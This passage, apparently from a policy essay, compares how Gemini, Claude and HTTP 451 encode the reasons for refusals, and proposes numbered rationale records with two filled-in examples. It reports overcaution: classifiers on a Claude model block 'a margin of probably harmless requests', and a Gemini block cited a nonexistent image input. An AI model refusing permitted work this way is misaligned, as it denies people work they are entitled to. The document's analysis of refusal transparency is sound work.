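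Google's Gemini models have a longer list of codes, with one set for blocking a prompt and another for stopping an answer, according to Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*. The vaguest is OTHER, which Google says may apply "due to the prompt's language, or because it contains other harmful content". The first reason is close to a capability weakness, and the second is a hazard. A company in Iceland that received this code wouldn't know whether to translate its prompt or remove something dangerous from it. The distinction is clearly possible, since another Google software kit has a separate LANGUAGE code for answers in unsupported languages, according to generative-ai-python's *google.generativeai.protos.Candidate.FinishReason*.

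Other Gemini codes differ according to who set the limit. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the code SAFETY marks answers stopped by a filter that customers can adjust and that is off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. On those models, a SAFETY block probably reflects a choice by the company that built the product. PROHIBITED_CONTENT comes from a filter that customers can't adjust, and is usually returned for child sexual abuse material.

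Google can include a message when it blocks a request, but the message may not help. In *Getting PROHIBITED_CONTENT error with Gemini 3 pro API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports getting this error while paraphrasing a line of text. The message attributed the block to an input image and linked to Google's use policy. If the user described the task correctly, that explanation was wrong. It also gave only the rule, not the reason for it.

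When a Gemini model itself declines to make an unsafe image, Google Cloud reports the code STOP, which also marks a normal finish. An auditor who counted only the codes would record the refusal as a completed answer.

The web's code for legal blocks, 451, is much narrower. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) reserves it for responses to a legal demand. The operator should explain who made the demand, which law applies, and which people and material it covers. Bray's sample notice cites the Lex Julia Majestatis as grounds for blocking the People's Front of Judea in the Roman province of Judea.

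Bray adds two warnings that also apply to AI. A request may still fail after the legal demand ends, because something else may block it. And some authorities may forbid the operator to reveal that they made a demand, so a missing code doesn't prove that there was no legal reason. If a company withdraws from a country merely to avoid legal risk, as Meta seems to have done with its multimodal Llama models in Europe, the code wouldn't fit, because nobody has demanded the block.

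| Code | Reason types it can express | What it merges or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: "cyber" and "bio" | Demonstrated hazard, precaution | Merges the two |
| Claude: "frontier_llm" | Business choice | Leaves out the precaution that Anthropic described in the system card |
| Claude: "reasoning_extraction" | None | Describes the request without a reason |
| Claude: "general_harms" | None specifically | Merges every type of reason behind the rest of the usage policy |
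| Claude: null | None | Leaves out the reason altogether |
| Gemini: SAFETY | Demonstrated hazard, precaution, business choice | Merges concern about harm with the deployer's own preferences |
| Gemini: PROHIBITED_CONTENT | Legal requirement, ethical commitment | Merges the two |
| Gemini: RECITATION, for answers that may repeat a source | Legal requirement, business choice | Merges copyright law with a wish to avoid lawsuits |
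| Gemini: OTHER | None specifically | Merges unsupported languages with harmful content |
| HTTP 451 | Legal requirement | Leaves the other five types to more general codes |

None of Claude's categories identifies a capability weakness or a legal requirement. A developer could add codes for these, but a single word can't record several sets of reasons. Returning the number of the relevant rationale record with each refusal would be more useful. The customer could then look up the public part of the record, and an auditor could look up the rest. Nygard numbered his records and never reused a number, and doing the same here would keep the references valid after a restriction changed.

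### Two filled-in records

The first record is for the transcription model. All its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction and scope | Customers may not use version 2 of the hosted model to transcribe calls to emergency call centres. Other helplines may use it |
| Reasons | Legal requirement: the home country's telecoms law requires certification, which the model lacks. Capability weakness: errors on noisy calls. Business choice: no uptime guarantee |
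| Sets that are enough alone | {law}; {capability weakness, no uptime guarantee}. Only the second applies abroad |
| Evidence | The text of the law; a test on 2,000 noisy calls, in which the model got 9% of street names wrong; server logs showing 44 hours of downtime last year |
| Date and status | 3 March 2026; in force |
| Owner | Head of speech products |
| Who may grant exemptions | The owner, for trials abroad in which staff also take notes. Nobody at the company can waive the law |
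| Lifting condition | Repeal of the law or certification of the model; and either fewer than 1% of street names wrong on the same test, or a contract that guarantees uptime |
| Review date | Before each new version, and by 3 March 2027 at the latest |
| Who may read it | Everyone, except that only auditors may hear the recorded calls |

The restriction doesn't cover the breakdown service that wanted to transcribe calls from motorists. But the model gets about one street name in eleven wrong on noisy calls, so the service's staff should confirm each location with the caller.

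The second record describes a real restriction, the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5. It draws on Anthropic's launch post, the June 30 update and the October 2026 help page *Cyber Verification Program*. The reason types are inferred.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction and scope | Classifiers block exploit writing and other offensive tasks, plus a margin of probably harmless requests. Secure code review and patching known flaws remain available. Exact boundary: not stated |
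| Reasons | Demonstrated hazard, because the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. Precaution, for the safety margin |
| Sets that are enough alone | Not stated |
| Evidence | Anthropic's cyber tests and the results of outside attacks on the classifiers |
| Date and status | 9 June 2026; stricter since 1 July 2026; still in force on Fable models |
| Owner | Anthropic. Responsible person or team: not stated |
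| Who may grant exemptions | Anthropic, by giving approved applicants other models with fewer blocks. It reviews applicants for the highest tier with the US government |
| Lifting condition | For the dangerous core: not stated. For the margin: Anthropic intends to reduce false positives but has stated no target |
| Review date | Not stated |
| Who may read it | The public can read the sources above. Whether Anthropic keeps a fuller internal record: not stated |

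The row on exemptions is the most complete. Anthropic offers three tiers of access, aims to answer within seven business days and lists what may count against an applicant. A company turned down because Anthropic can't confirm its identity could supply better documents. One that mainly serves armed forces or police would find its problem harder to fix, because Anthropic worries that such customers might pass on or repurpose the model's abilities.

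Of the empty fields, the condition for lifting the restriction matters more than the name of the responsible team. Customers can manage without the name as long as Anthropic's own staff know it, but a security firm planning its next product would want to know whether Anthropic is waiting for safeguards that withstand attack, for better defences at the companies that attackers target, or for neither.

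The stricter classifier of 1 July needs its own entry because the reasons for it differ from those for the original classifiers. If Anthropic had added it only to end the export control order, the company could have removed it once the order ended. Anthropic kept it, perhaps because it found the extra protection useful or because removing the classifier might have brought the order back.
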